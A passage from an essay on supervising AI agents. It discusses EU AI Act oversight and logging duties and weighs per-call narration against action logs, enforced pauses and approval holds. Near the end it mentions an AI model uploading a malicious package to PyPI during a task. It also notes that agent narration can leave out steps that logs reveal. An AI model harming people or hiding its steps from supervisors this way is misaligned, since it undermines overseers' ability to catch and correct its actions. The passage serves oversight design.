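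Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that the measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
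- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

Neither article mentions narration, though a provider could offer it as one way to help people monitor a system and interpret its output. But reports that give readers false confidence, as the interface with green check marks did, would work against the requirement on automation bias.

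Stopping the agent "in a safe state" also requires more than a button that halts it immediately. If the migrating agent is halfway through switching the applications to the new server, a good stop procedure would finish or undo the switch first.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough for Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or breakdowns in oversight. On that view, a complete record of the migration would presumably also show whether the supervisor saw a warning and what they did about it. The agent's narration wouldn't include that information either.

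The duties don't apply yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives a start date of August 2, 2028.

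### When a sentence for every call is worth reading

Blanket narration makes the most sense when the task is short and a mistake would be serious. An agent that changes the settings of a hospital's network in ten calls would write ten sentences, which a supervisor could read in a minute. The software could also hold every call for approval without much delay. On a task like this, the supervisor's attention is unlikely to wander, and few of the sentences would be routine.

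A supervisor could also reasonably require narration from unfamiliar agents. The participants in the car study wanted more detail from an assistant they didn't yet know. A supervisor has an additional reason to want it, because comparing a new agent's narration with its log during rehearsals can show what the agent tends to leave out. Reading the narration of ten rehearsed migrations would take two hours, plus the time for the comparison, which is reasonable if the agent will later run hundreds of them.

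Supervisors can also learn from narration. Udell recommends watching agents work to learn the tools they use. He also quotes the software developer Dave Winer, who said that productivity soared when his team began to narrate their work on internal blogs. That is one manager's impression of his own product, and his team wrote for colleagues who could learn from them. Still, a supervisor who has followed several migrations closely should know that a count comes after every copy, and may notice when the count is missing.

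Another argument for requiring a sentence before every call is that the agent can't choose which calls to mention. But the action log is a better safeguard against omissions, because it also shows the timeouts.

The case against blanket narration is strongest for long tasks that nobody watches. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about how the company Cognition uses Claude Fable 5, a member of Cognition's team describes going to bed and waking to find that the model had worked for eight hours straight. The story is on Anthropic's own site, so it naturally shows the model at its best. At the migration's pace, an agent would write 960 sentences in that time. Reading them all in the morning would take more than an hour and a half and would be too late to prevent anything that had happened overnight. A supervisor would do better to require a final report and a hold on irreversible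 steps during the night.

Even people who build agents are selective about what they check. Willison (2026), who interviewed two members of Anthropic's Claude Code team, reports that the team still reviews critical changes by hand but relies increasingly on automated review for the product's outer layers. Code can usually wait for review, whereas a live task may not, but a supervisor of live tasks also has limited attention.

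A supervisor can get most of the benefits of blanket narration from a log of what happened, an enforced pause that gives time to act, and a short explanation, with evidence, of the agent's reasons for the deletion. This arrangement works less well when nobody can list the dangerous steps in advance. A company that required approval only for deletions and payments wouldn't have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from uploading its malicious package to PyPI, although the model's narration probably wouldn't have helped either.
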